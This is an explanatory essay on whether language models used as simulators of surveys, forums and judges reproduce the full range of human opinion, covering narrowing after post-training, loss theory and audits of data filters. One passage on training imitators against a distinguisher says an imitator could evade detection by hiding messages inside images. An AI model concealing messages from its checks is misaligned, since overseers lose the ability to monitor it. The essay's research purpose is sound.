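# Whether language models trained to imitate human authors reflect the full range of human opinion

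## What it would mean for a simulator to reflect the range of opinion

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing, most of it by people. It can therefore generate text that people might have written, and researchers have started to use models as simulators, meaning stand-ins for survey respondents, critics and judges. Researchers disagree about how fully a simulator's output reflects the range of human opinion, especially the views that few people hold and the comments that other people disliked.

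Take a town's online forum. Somebody trains a model on ten years of its comments, each stored with the score that other members gave it, then feeds in a new post proposing a charge for street parking and generates a hundred replies. Eighty strongly support the charge, fifteen mildly support it, four mildly oppose it and one strongly opposes it. (The essayist Gwern, in *Virtual Comments*, proposed much the same set-up for the discussion forum LessWrong, so that authors could read simulated criticism of a draft before posting it.)

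Before treating those replies as the forum's opinion, a town official would need to check whether the trainers had every comment or only the ones that moderators left up, and whether members who comment think like members who only read. The official would also need to check whether the prompt asked for replies with high scores, and whether later training to make the model polite and useful reduced the number of angry opponents. Finally, the official would need to know whether strong opponents would have written one in a hundred of the real members' replies, or five.

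All of these bear on whether the simulator is faithful, which here means only that it reproduces the response distribution. A response distribution is the share of a named population that gives each possible response to a question. The responses don't have to be true or sensible. If a fifth of the members wrongly believe that the charge would pay for a new library, a fifth of the simulated replies should rest on the same mistake.

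### One model, many authors

During training, the training program gives the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The program then adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty at each step, called log-loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, so confident mistakes bring large penalties. Where people continue the same opening in different ways, the model gets a lower average penalty by spreading the probability over the different continuations.

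A model with only this training is a base model. To generate a reply, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Because each draw is random, a hundred runs on the same post can give a hundred different replies. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before each draw. Values below 1 shift probability towards the most likely tokens, and values above 1 spread it more evenly.

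*Simulators* (janus, 2022), the best-known account of what this loop produces, compares the model to the laws of physics and the characters in its text to objects that move under those laws. The model can generate a furious motorist in one reply and a patient town planner in the next, and neither character's opinion is the model's. On this view, one can ask which characters a given prompt brings out and how often, but it makes little sense to ask what the model itself thinks about parking. The essay also argues that training on prediction favours realism over correctness, since a good predictor of people has to predict their errors too.

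This hopeful part of the case for simulators is based on the training objective, not on survey evidence. janus cautions that the training text may be a biased or limited sample of the situations one cares about, which matters a great deal for opinion. Many different rules would then fit the text equally well but differ outside it.

The chatbots most people use are post-trained models, which developers make by training a base model further to follow instructions and please human raters. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes this change as a simulator coming to play a single character, the helpful, harmless and honest Assistant. If so, a model asked for a motorist's view gives the Assistant's impression of a motorist, and a hundred such impressions may vary less than the views of a hundred motorists. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026), which compares base and post-trained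 models on survey questions, also offers a simpler explanation, that post-training may make the output less random without giving the model a character. The paper does not decide between the two. Both explanations predict narrowing, which means that a simulator's responses vary less than human ones. Papers on the subject also call this mode collapse, variance collapse or persona collapse.

### Stand-ins for human judgment

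Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems act as people intend, have a particular interest in this question. They study scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and their experiments on it often use a weaker model in place of the human supervisor. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) used weaker models to judge debates between stronger ones and left the comparison with human judges to future work.

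*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people, in which debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% on questions about scientific and technological discoveries. Weaker models, some of them given simulated prior beliefs, showed no comparable gain in most settings, and in some their accuracy fell. Testing debate only on model judges would therefore have underestimated how much it helps people.

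Simulated people can misrepresent the spread of opinion, which is a separate problem from inaccuracy. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) built AI agents that represent individual people in discussions of AI safety policy. They developed the system on simulated participants before recruiting 746 human ones, and warned that they did not intend the simulated participants as accurate forecasts of human behaviour. In 1,000 simulated deliberations about rules for swarms of AI agents, the simulated people were so easily satisfied that every discussion ended at the earliest round the system allowed. To get lasting disagreement, the team had to switch to a task of dividing up a fixed budget, where more for one priority means less for another. Real people might also readily agree to a loosely worded policy statement, and without a human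 group on the same task, we can't tell how much of the agreement came from the simulation.

A more ambitious plan is to have the chatbot itself use simulated people. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that answers a contentious question by consulting simulations of individuals from a chosen population and combining their outputs into one answer.

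### The population, the writers and the collected text

Any such plan has to specify whom it represents, and it is easy to get this wrong. Kraiczy and colleagues carefully distinguish the population, which may number in the millions, from a random sample of, say, a thousand people who are simulated, and from the perhaps ten simulations consulted on a given question. They prove that the sample needs to grow only with the logarithm of the population for the consulted simulations to approximately represent everyone. The quality of that representation still depends on how closely each simulation matches its human, which no theorem guarantees. Their experiments, which had no access to the humans' own preferences, check the consulted simulations against the other simulations.

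With the parking post, "the forum's opinion" could mean the opinion of all members, which a poll would try to measure. It could also mean the opinion of the members who write, who probably have stronger feelings and more free time, or the balance of views in the text that the trainers collected. A member who posts forty comments a week counts once among the members, once among the writers, and forty times in the text. Training a model to predict this text pushes it toward that last balance of views. The balance matches the writers' opinion only if the collection represents them fairly, and it matches all members' opinion only if the writers also resemble the members who only read.

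A single, ordinary selection step can make the text taken from a forum much less representative of it. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) audited Reddit Answers, a feature that composes answers to search queries out of Reddit comments. Comments with a score of zero or below made up 5.1% of those the system fetched but only 0.53% of those it selected. The median selected comment was at the 91st percentile of its thread by score, compared with the 45th for comments passed over. These figures describe how comments are chosen for answers, not the training set of any model, but a simulator trained on the selected comments would see disliked comments at about a tenth of their share among the fetched ones.

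The gap between writers and the population is harder to see because there are no comments from the people who did not write any. United States agencies invite public comments on proposed rules, and *DOCKET* (2026) tests whether language models can reproduce the perspectives in them. The models scored between 0.43 and 0.66 on overall agreement. Real commenters, drawn at random and compared with the other comments on the same rule, scored 0.75, which makes 0.75 a fairer target for a model than 1. A model that reached it would represent the people and organisations that file comments, but most Americans never file one.

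### Rare responses and disliked ones

A minority response is one that a small share of the population gives, whatever its quality, whereas raters or voters scored a low-rated response low, however many people hold the view.

Suppose a shopkeeper replies to the forum post about the parking charge that it would push his deliveries to before dawn, and attaches his delivery log. Perhaps three members in a hundred would raise this point, but his comment gets the highest rating in the thread. Twenty other members write only "Yes, charge them." Half the forum agrees with them, but voters still push their comments below zero because they add nothing to the discussion.

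If the official asks the simulator only for replies with high scores, the results include the shopkeeper but not the twenty, so the majority looks smaller than it is. Restricting simulated responses to those with a stated property, such as a high rating or an author from a particular group, is called conditioning. On another topic, the same request might remove an unpopular minority and make the majority look larger. A single score can't separate the two cases, because voters use it to mean both "I agree" and "this was worth reading". Some forums now take separate votes on each.

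### Counting replies and asking for percentages

The official in the example used emulation, which means generating many individual responses, then sorting and counting them. The alternative is estimation, which means asking the model what percentage of the members would strongly support the charge, mildly support it, and so on.

Grief-Albert and colleagues, who introduced these two terms, tried both methods on questions from a Pew Research Center survey of Americans. To emulate with a base model, they wrote the start of an interview in which the interviewer asks the survey question, then let the model continue from the participant's answer. To emulate a Democrat, they added an earlier exchange in which the participant identifies as one. They drew 100 continuations per question without showing the model the answer options, and a second model sorted each continuation into an option. The sorting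 adds some error, since the second model agreed with a human annotator on 74% of a sample of 200. To estimate, they gave a model the question and its answer options and asked what percentage of people would choose each.

A model can be good at one of these and poor at the other, as they found when comparing base and post-trained models. In a toy case from *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told a model the bias of a coin and instructed it to simulate a flip. The probabilities it gave heads and tails as the next token were far from the stated bias, though it came much closer when it wrote out the percentages or produced a string of 30 flips. A good estimate of the forum's opinion is therefore no evidence that the hundred replies are any good, and it gives the official no arguments to read.

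### Measuring the distance

Suppose a careful poll of the members finds that 50% strongly support the charge, 30% mildly support it, 15% mildly oppose it and 5% strongly oppose it. The simulator's figures for the same four positions were 80%, 15%, 4% and 1%.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

½ × (0.30 + 0.15 + 0.11 + 0.04) = 0.30

Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. It equals the largest difference between the two distributions in the share of responses that fall in any one answer or set of answers, which here is the 30 points on strong support. Meister and colleagues measure how well a model matches a set of populations by averaging this distance over questions and groups.

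Wasserstein distance applies to ordered answers and counts how far probability has to move along the scale. To turn the simulator's distribution into the members', 30 points must cross the boundary between strong and mild support, 15 must cross from support to opposition, and 4 must cross from mild to strong opposition:

0.30 + 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.49

Normalised entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is. It is −Σ p log p, summed over the answers and divided by the logarithm of the number of answers, so 1 means an even split and 0 means that everyone gives the same answer. The entropy is 0.82 for the members' answers and 0.46 for the simulator's, so the simulator's answers are less spread out.

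Some other simulators, set against the same members, show where each measure is blind.

| Simulator's answers (%) | Total variation | Wasserstein | Normalised entropy (members: 0.82) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 15 / 4 / 1 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 / 15 / 30 / 50 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.82 |
| 50 / 30 / 20 / 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.74 |

Total variation distance ignores the order of the answers and doesn't show whether they are too concentrated or too spread out. It is the same for the narrowed simulator and for one that spreads its answers evenly regardless of the question. Wasserstein distance accounts for order but treats every step on the scale as equal, and the step from mild support to mild opposition may matter more to the official than the others. Entropy ignores which answers are common, so a simulator that reversed the forum's opinions would still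 match the forum's entropy exactly.

The last row matters most for minority responses. The simulator there never produces a strong opponent, yet it scores as nearly perfect on both distances because they weight each answer by how many people give it. The original simulator has the same fault in a milder form. It cuts strong opposition to a fifth of its real share, which contributes only 0.02 of the 0.30.

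A raw score also needs a baseline. On the benchmark *SimBench* (2025), an even split across the answers has an average total variation distance of 0.348 from the human answers. On the survey questions of Grief-Albert and colleagues, the distance is 0.271. A simulator scoring 0.30 would therefore do better than an even split on *SimBench* but worse than one on the survey questions. Even a perfect simulator would not score zero from a limited number of draws. Meister and colleagues drew 30 answers at a time from the true human distributions and still measured an average distance of 0.115. A view that 1% of the members hold will be missing from a hundred draws about 37% of the time.

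All of these measures are applied after someone has sorted the replies into four categories. The shopkeeper's argument about deliveries and a pensioner's worry about fines may both count as mild opposition. A simulator that gave only the delivery argument for mild opposition could still match the poll exactly.

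## Theory: what training on prediction guarantees, and where the guarantee stops

The log-loss that developers use in training is stricter than any of those distances. Its average is lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of its training text exactly, including the shopkeeper's argument about deliveries and the pensioner's worry about fines. This mathematical result is sound and gives reason to hope that a base model keeps the whole range of opinion, but the guarantee is much weaker for rare opinions than for common ones.

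### Why an exact copy has the lowest loss

Let p(x) be the share of comments in the source of the training text that read x, and q(x) the probability that the model gives to x. The average loss splits into two parts:

−Σ p(x) ln q(x) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

The first part of the loss is the entropy of the comments. It measures how unpredictable they are, and no model can reduce it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model, which is never negative. Its negative is Σ p ln(q/p). Since ln u is at most u − 1, this sum is at most Σ (q − p), which is zero or less, and equality requires q(x) = p(x) for every comment. Therefore, only a model with exactly the data's distribution has the lowest possible loss.

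The entropy of the forum's four positions is 1.14 nats (a nat is the unit of log-loss when the logarithm is natural). The narrowed simulator, which gives the positions 80%, 15%, 4% and 1%, has a KL divergence of 0.25, so its loss is 1.14 + 0.25 = 1.39. The loss falls steadily as those percentages move in a straight line towards the members' own, and reaches 1.14 only when they match.

Training scores each token rather than the whole comment, but the optimum is the same, because the probability of a comment is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) point out that this equivalence holds only if one ignores the computation required. A person can write a sentence stating the prime factors of an eleven-digit number by choosing the primes first and multiplying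 them, but a model that continues the sentence from the number has to factorise it. Predicting opinions about parking doesn't require anything that hard, but a member usually settles on a view before writing, so the model has to give each possible view the right probability from the first word.

The penalty for a comment also grows without limit as the probability the model assigns to it approaches zero. The simulator that never produced a strong opponent had a total variation distance of only 0.05 from the members, but its log-loss is infinite because one member in twenty is a strong opponent, and the simulator assigns zero probability to what they write.

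In *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015), Theis, van den Oord and Bethge showed the effect by fitting a single bell-shaped distribution to data with several clusters. Minimising the KL divergence gave a wide distribution that covered all the data but also covered regions with none. Minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure without the infinite penalty, gave a distribution that fitted one cluster well and ignored other parts of the data. A predictor too simple for its training text should therefore tend to add implausible comments before it omits real ones altogether.

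### What it costs to lose a rare opinion

Suppose that 1% of comments on posts like this one call for banning cars from the town centre altogether, and that the model gives such comments a total probability of 0.1%. Suppose also that it is otherwise perfect, so that it words each kind of comment as people do. Its excess loss is

0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.999) ≈ 0.014 nats per comment

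The model's loss on each comment calling for a ban is 2.3 nats higher than it should be, but only one comment in a hundred calls for a ban, and the loss on the other ninety-nine is slightly lower. For comments of 200 tokens, the average excess is about 0.00007 nats per token.

| Model's share for a view in 1% of comments | Excess loss per comment (nats) | Excess loss per token | Chance that 100 replies omit the view |
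|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 37% |
| 0.5% | 0.002 | 0.00001 | 61% |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 0.00007 | 90% |
| 0.01% | 0.036 | 0.00018 | 99% |
| 0 | infinite | infinite | 100% |

Raising the probability of one ordinary word in each comment from 50% to 51% would lower the model's loss by 0.020 nats, which is more than it would gain by restoring the missing calls for a ban. Predicting a 58 to 42 split on an evenly divided question would raise the loss about as much as leaving out nine-tenths of those calls. Nobody can read this excess loss off a training curve, because the measured loss also includes the entropy of what people write, which is unknown.

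Training can still correct the error. Over 10,000 comments on similar posts, the excess loss adds up to about 140 nats, which is overwhelming evidence that the correct figure is 1% rather than 0.1%, and a model with spare capacity could learn it. But a falling loss is very weak evidence that the model has done so, since better predictions of spelling, grammar and the majority's arguments would also lower the loss.

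*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) argues that events which look negligible during training can become almost certain to occur when a model is used at large scale. The town official has only a hundred replies, so a rare opinion may not appear in them at all.

### How close to the optimum a model must get

No real model reaches the exact optimum, but Cao and Vempala prove a guarantee for models that come near it. The guarantee concerns tests that read a prompt and the next k tokens and return yes or no, for example on whether a comment calls for a car ban. A test's advantage is the difference between its rate of yes answers on the model's text and on human text. If a test has an advantage of ε, then shifting the model's probabilities away from text the test flags would cut the loss by at least ε²/4k per token. So once making the model slightly larger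 no longer cuts the loss by that much, no test up to a given size can have an advantage above ε. The proof covers recurrent neural networks, an older design than the transformers behind today's chatbots, and it assumes that training finds the lowest loss available at each size.

For the car ban, the advantage is at most 0.009, the gap between 1% and 0.1%. With k at 200 tokens, ε²/4k is about 0.0000001 nats per token. This is a worst-case figure, and correcting the error would reduce the loss by about 700 times as much, but the guarantee applies only when training has exhausted improvements that small. The theorem's bound on the model's size also grows with 1/ε⁴, so it is 10,000 times larger for a gap of 0.9 percentage points than for one of 9. With an ε of 0.01, a model that never called for a ban would still count as indistinguishable from the forum.

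Training may do better than the worst case. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that training should already have made any easy change that lowers the loss, such as reducing a model's confidence if it gives its top answers 70% probability but they are right only 60% of the time. To check, they drew 50 answers per question from each model, grouped them by meaning, and compared the largest group's share with how often that group's answer was correct. On four sets of mathematics and factual questions, the two agreed closely for nearly all base models that answered directly, even small ones.

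The argument requires that the model can predict, before it starts an answer, how likely it is to give each kind of answer. That seems plausible for a question about a parking charge. But the main result covers only the most likely answer, and an adjustment that reduces loss by 0.00007 nats per token may not count as an easy improvement. Calibration is also an average over questions, so a model could be well calibrated overall while giving dissenting views too little probability on parking and too much on library hours.

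### Measurements on rare text

Errors on rare text are hard to measure because nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence. To get around this, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, used a model in place of human writers. They trained a version of GPT-2, a small early language model, on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as an artificial language in which they could compute the exact probability of any sentence. They then trained new models on a million sentences of that language.

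The fresh models gave new sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences. Training on up to 30 million sentences reduced the shortfall, but the improvement levelled off. The models had put the missing probability on ill-formed text rather than on common sentences. The researchers made the ill-formed text by swapping, deleting, inserting and substituting tokens.

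A sentence can be rare even when the opinion it expresses is common. "Yes, charge them" is a common view in common words, but a long comment in favour of the charge is a rare sentence expressing the same view. The experiment doesn't separate rare sentences from rare opinions.

In newer comparisons with actual people, models do better on rare answers. In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, Jacobs and Grobol (2026) used 3,085 unfinished sentences, each completed with a single word by at least 100 people. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people most often wrote "hive", "swarm" or "bee". Jacobs and Grobol compared the answers with the probabilities from Pythia, a family of base models. The best-fitting model gave a probability of only about 25% to words that three-quarters of people wrote, but its probabilities for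 words that 1% wrote were about right on average. When they rescaled the probabilities to cover only words that people had written, the model still gave most answers too little probability, and perhaps gave the most common ones slightly too much.

This is evidence against a simple rule that models trained on prediction give rare answers too little probability, but it covers only single words and models of at most 2.8 billion parameters. An answer given by 1% of participants may come from one person, and an average over many such answers can hide large errors in both directions. The training text also came from web pages and books, not from people filling in blanks, so some of the mismatch may be a difference between populations. Neither experiment found that models shifted much probability from minority answers to the majority answer. Where simulators do produce a narrower range of opinion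 than people hold, the prediction objective is probably not the main cause.

### A mixture of possible authors

A base model has to continue text without knowing who wrote it. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues describe this as inference about hidden facts: the words so far make some states of the world more likely than others, and the model's prediction averages over those states. They offer it as a way of thinking about predictors, and make no claim that a network literally runs the calculation. If a stands for a type of author, then

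q(next token | text) = Σ P(a | text) × P(next token | a, text)

where P(a | text) is proportional to how common that type of author is, multiplied by how likely such an author is to have written the text so far.

Suppose the model that starts with a 0.1% probability that an author supports the car ban, instead of 1%, reads a comment whose first sentence is a hundred times as likely to come from a supporter as from another member. Its probability that the author is a supporter rises to 9%, when it should be 50%. After a second sentence of the same kind, it rises to 91%, when it should be 99%. The tenfold error has almost gone, and the model can finish the comment convincingly.

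Misjudging how common a view is adds little to a model's training loss, because the error affects only the few tokens where the author's side is becoming clear. Showing that a model can argue for a minority view when given its opening lines is therefore no evidence that it would produce that view at the right rate when given only the post.

A model can predict text well even if almost everything it generates from scratch is useless. Theis and colleagues show this with an extreme case, a mixture that draws 99% of its samples from a useless model and 1% from a good one. The mixture's loss on a whole text is at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, higher than the good model's, however long the text is. On a 200-token comment, that is at most 0.023 nats per token. (They worked with images, but the arithmetic is the same.) Yet when the mixture continues a long enough stretch of real text, it behaves almost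 exactly like the good model, because the useless one would hardly ever have produced that stretch.

A model can misrepresent the range of opinion when the prompt gives too little information about the author. A post about parking, for example, could come from a town's forum or from a national site for cyclists. Suppose 1% of replies on the forum and 20% on the cycling site call for a car ban. If the model assigns a 70% probability to the forum and 30% to the cycling site, 6.7% of its replies will call for a ban, which matches neither population. If the post came from the forum, the model makes this minority look nearly seven times as large as it is. It might make the same minority look smaller than it is if the other possible source were a motorists' site.

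Adding "from the town forum" to the prompt helps less than one might expect. Hubinger and colleagues stress that a prompt can supply only observations, not facts about the world. The phrase makes the model more likely to produce whatever tends to follow such a phrase in its training text, which may include news stories and parodies. They suggest that training on text labelled with its web address would give more reliable control, although a label can also be wrong or faked.

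A second difficulty is that the model always predicts from human text in training, but when it generates a reply, it also predicts from the tokens it has just produced. A strange token then becomes evidence about the author, and the tokens after it grow stranger. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) measured this drift in base models with up to 72 billion parameters, on encyclopaedia articles, stories and code. The models' loss per token stayed level or fell slightly over the course of human text, but the entropy of their predictions kept rising as they generated text of up to 1,024 tokens.

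Larger models drifted about as much as small ones on prose, though size helped more on code. The proposed explanation is that human text always contains more rare items that a model has seen only once, and generating one can derail the text that follows. At one illustrative rate of improvement, cutting the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. Drift has less room to build up in a 200-token comment than in a story, and it adds noise without shifting opinions toward one side. But the usual remedy, suppressing unlikely tokens, reduces diversity.

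### Predicting the collection, not the town

So far, the example has assumed that the car ban appears in the training text at its true rate of 1%. Hubinger and colleagues compare the training text to the output of a camera. The camera is the whole process that turns the world into data: what people post, what a scraper downloads, what a filter removes and how a program splits the remaining text into tokens. Prediction trains the model to match the camera's output.

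Suppose that moderators delete nine-tenths of the calls for a car ban as off-topic. If 100 of 10,000 comments made that call, 10 of them remain among the 9,910 comments left. The view now makes up about 0.1% of the collected text, and a model that gives it that share has no excess loss. The badly fitted model above also gave the view 0.1%, but here more training would not raise the figure.

The camera picture also suggests which details a model will get right. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a model can't simulate an author alone, because what people write depends on their surroundings. They expect it to represent an author's immediate surroundings in more detail than distant ones, since each added detail improves prediction less. On the forum, the shopkeeper's objection depends on when his suppliers deliver, but modeling that schedule would help predict few other comments. A participant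 in the online discussion *Just Imitate Humans?* raises the opposite worry, that a predictor may use capacity on people's quirks and slips when what matters is their values and reasoning. Log-loss doesn't distinguish between quirks and values. A habit of misspelling "parking" that appears in a tenth of comments may well take up more of the model's capacity than an argument that appears in a hundredth.

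### Training an imitator against a judge

In alignment research, Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* compares two ways to train a system to imitate people. Likelihood training scores the system's predictions by log-loss. In adversarial training, one model produces answers, a second model (the distinguisher) tries to tell them from human answers, and the first is scored on how well it fools the second.

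According to the article, the adversarial method can expose a bad imitator. If humans always solve their Sudoku puzzles and the imitator doesn't, the distinguisher can detect the difference by checking the solutions. A likelihood score doesn't show how good an imitator is in absolute terms, because nobody knows how low the loss could go. Also, a behaviour that is easy to imitate may be hard to assign probabilities to. But the adversarial method has a weakness that likelihood training avoids, according to the article: an imitator may differ from people in ways the distinguisher can't detect, such as by hiding messages inside pictures of cats.

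Likelihood training is much better than adversarial training at keeping a rare view, such as the call for a car ban, from vanishing. An imitator that never calls for a ban still produces only comments that some real member might have written. A distinguisher that sees one comment at a time, half of them human, can use the omission to be right at most 50.5% of the time. Omitting the view gives a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.0035 nats, and this divergence is what adversarial training approximates in theory, though in practice its objective can be quite different. The same omission makes the log-loss infinite. However, likelihood training also penalises a model only slightly if it makes the view rarer without removing it.

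Some researchers think a system can be trusted if it can't be distinguished from a human. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator would be very unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and few who did would accept its extinction, so a system that took control and let humanity die out would be an extremely poor imitation and easy to distinguish from a person. A participant in *Just Imitate Humans?* argues similarly that observed human behaviour would immediately rule out the hypothesis that people plan like a power-seeking superintelligence.

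This reasoning about extinction, whatever its merits, doesn't carry over to the spread of opinion. It relies on a single act that would reveal the imitator, and leaving out an opinion involves no such act. The evidence also builds up slowly. If 1% of human comments mention a ban, a sample of a hundred favours that figure over 0.1% by odds of only about four to one, on a geometric average. In more than a third of such samples nobody mentions a ban, and the data then favour the wrong figure by about 2.5 to 1.

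If no test could tell the imitator's replies from the members', in batches of any size, the two distributions would be identical and the simulator would be faithful by definition. Passing a test on single replies is much weaker evidence of faithfulness. If a judge received a hundred replies at a time, either all human or all from the imitator that never mentions a ban, the judge could identify the source about 82% of the time just by checking whether any reply mentions one.

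## Audits of training text: whose opinions are collected and which are filtered out

Even a model that passed every such test would only match the text it was trained on. An opinion reaches that text only if somebody writes it down and the developers' filters don't remove the page. The developers also decide how many times to train the model on each remaining page. Writing, filtering and repetition can each change an opinion's share of the training text.

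### Who writes

A small share of users writes a large share of online comments. Kim and Noh (2025), in *Disproportionate Voices*, counted 260 million comments posted between 2008 and 2020 by 6.2 million users of Naver News, South Korea's largest news aggregator. The most active tenth of commenters wrote about 50% of the comments, while the least active half wrote 15%. The imbalance was largest for political news and rose during presidential elections. A 2019 study by Gibson, which *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025) cites, found a larger imbalance, with 1% of commenters writing 34.5% of the comments and 10% writing 66.8%.

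Those figures leave out people who read but never comment. According to the popular "90-9-1" rule, 90% of users only read, 9% contribute occasionally and 1% write most of the content, but Kim and Noh note that nobody has tested the rule rigorously.

Unequal posting distorts the mix of opinions in a body of text only if the heaviest posters hold different views from everyone else. Kim and Noh found that frequent commenters were more likely to post hostile comments, but the study didn't measure which side people took. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* comes closer, because it counted remarks that interrupted a conversation to question a claim. Of 294,988 people who commented on Facebook posts, only 7.1% ever wrote such a remark, and most of those did so once. Readers who doubted a claim without saying so left no text for a model to learn from.

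### From votes to quality filters

Developers discard most of the web text they collect, and some early filters relied on users' votes. For WebText, the training text of GPT-2 (2019), OpenAI took pages linked in Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, Reddit's tally of votes. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, point out that in 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were men, 43% were liberal and 19% were conservative. In an open copy of WebText, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, and mainstream news dominated.

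To filter web pages for GPT-3's training data, OpenAI used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. OpenAI trained it to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages with popular links from random pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. OpenAI was more likely to keep a Common Crawl page in the training data if it resembled the first group.

Votes still influence some current corpora, though less directly. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) describe DCLM, an open corpus they filtered with a classifier trained on 400,000 documents. Half were ordinary web pages, used as negative examples. The positive examples were 100,000 items from a collection of instructions and answers, and 100,000 question-and-answer pairs from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. For each Reddit question, they took the highest-karma answer,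 provided it scored at least 5 and the thread had at least three comments. They then used the classifier to score every web page and kept the top 10%. They preferred this recipe because models trained on the resulting text did better on benchmark tasks, which don't test whether a corpus covers the range of opinion.

The DCLM classifier scores a page using its single words and pairs of adjacent words, without any votes on the page itself. A page scores well if its wording resembles that of well-liked explanations. Two careful explanations of the parking charge, one for and one against, would probably get similar scores, while a page of replies saying "Yes, charge them" would probably score badly whatever the members thought of it. The filter therefore affects which opinions are kept mostly through how the people who hold them write.

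The DCLM classifier also makes odd mistakes. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) rebuilt this kind of classifier and found that it scored some well-formed, informative texts near 0% and some nonsensical ones at 100%. Other developers have still reused the DCLM classifier. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines it with a second one, so the preferences of one forum's voters now affect more than one corpus.

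FineWeb-Edu, another widely used corpus, selects pages using a model's judgment instead of votes. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), the corpus's developers had the chatbot Llama 3 score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, with a focus on primary and middle school. They trained a smaller model to copy those scores, applied it to the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb and kept pages that scored at least 3. This left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9%.

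Simpler rules had already filtered FineWeb. One drops any page on which at least 67% of the lines are shorter than 30 characters. "Yes, charge them." has 17 characters, so this rule would remove a thread made up mostly of such replies before anyone assessed its quality.

These findings all describe corpora whose developers publish their methods. Li and colleagues note that even for Llama, Mistral and Gemma, which anyone can download, the training text is not public and the documentation describes it only coarsely.

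### What the filters remove

In 2022, Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 high school newspapers in the United States. Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better educated areas got higher scores. The individual effects were modest. A rise of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees was associated with a rise of one percentage point in the average score. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

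Subject and style affected scores more. Among 10,000 opinion articles, one entirely about Trump and the presidential election would score 35 points higher than one about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. News articles from reliable and unreliable outlets scored about the same. A filter like this would probably keep a false claim written as news and might well drop a sound argument written in the first person.

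*The FineWeb Datasets* compares models trained on FineWeb and on FineWeb-Edu, its education-filtered subset, by perplexity, a form of average log-loss. The FineWeb model was generally better at predicting text from Reddit, from the forums 4chan and Gab, and from tweets in African American English, while the FineWeb-Edu model was better on Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code. The education filter had raised the share of pages about history, culture and politics, so a model can train on a larger share of political text and still become worse at predicting text from places where people argue about politics.

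*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) counted mentions of named entities, such as people and places, before and after filtering. Filtering with a list of sexual terms removed 1% to 4.2% of the mentions, while filters that keep documents resembling a reference collection removed 11.2% to 44.6%. Quality filters left most of the toxic text. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that open corpora often contain too little African American Language and misrepresent it.

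*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four filters for harmful text on Common Crawl sentences that mention gender or regional origin. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a list of sexual terms flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. For women and men the figures were 61.4% and 47.3%. A list of slurs, however, flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of cisgender people. Two student annotators, who read 500 sentences, would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. This last figure is limited evidence because it comes from only two people, and the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

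These audits count places, dialects and mentions of groups, but none measures how much text the filters keep from each side of an argument. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that quality filters often exclude whole communities and topics. An example from Stranisci and colleagues suggests that filters that react to vocabulary may let through divisive opinions expressed in ordinary words. Their annotators wanted to keep 54 sentences because the sentences expressed political viewpoints. The published example, which accuses Democrats of using asylum to bring in voters, passed all four filters, but guardrails, which are programs that screen a finished chatbot's inputs and outputs, flagged it.

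### How often the model sees what survives

A filter can repeat some text as well as drop some. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a model whose developers publish its training data, sorts web text by topic and quality, then drops the lowest-scoring 40% within each topic and repeats the best text up to seven times. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) adopts the same approach, with a separate repeat rate for each of twenty quality tiers.

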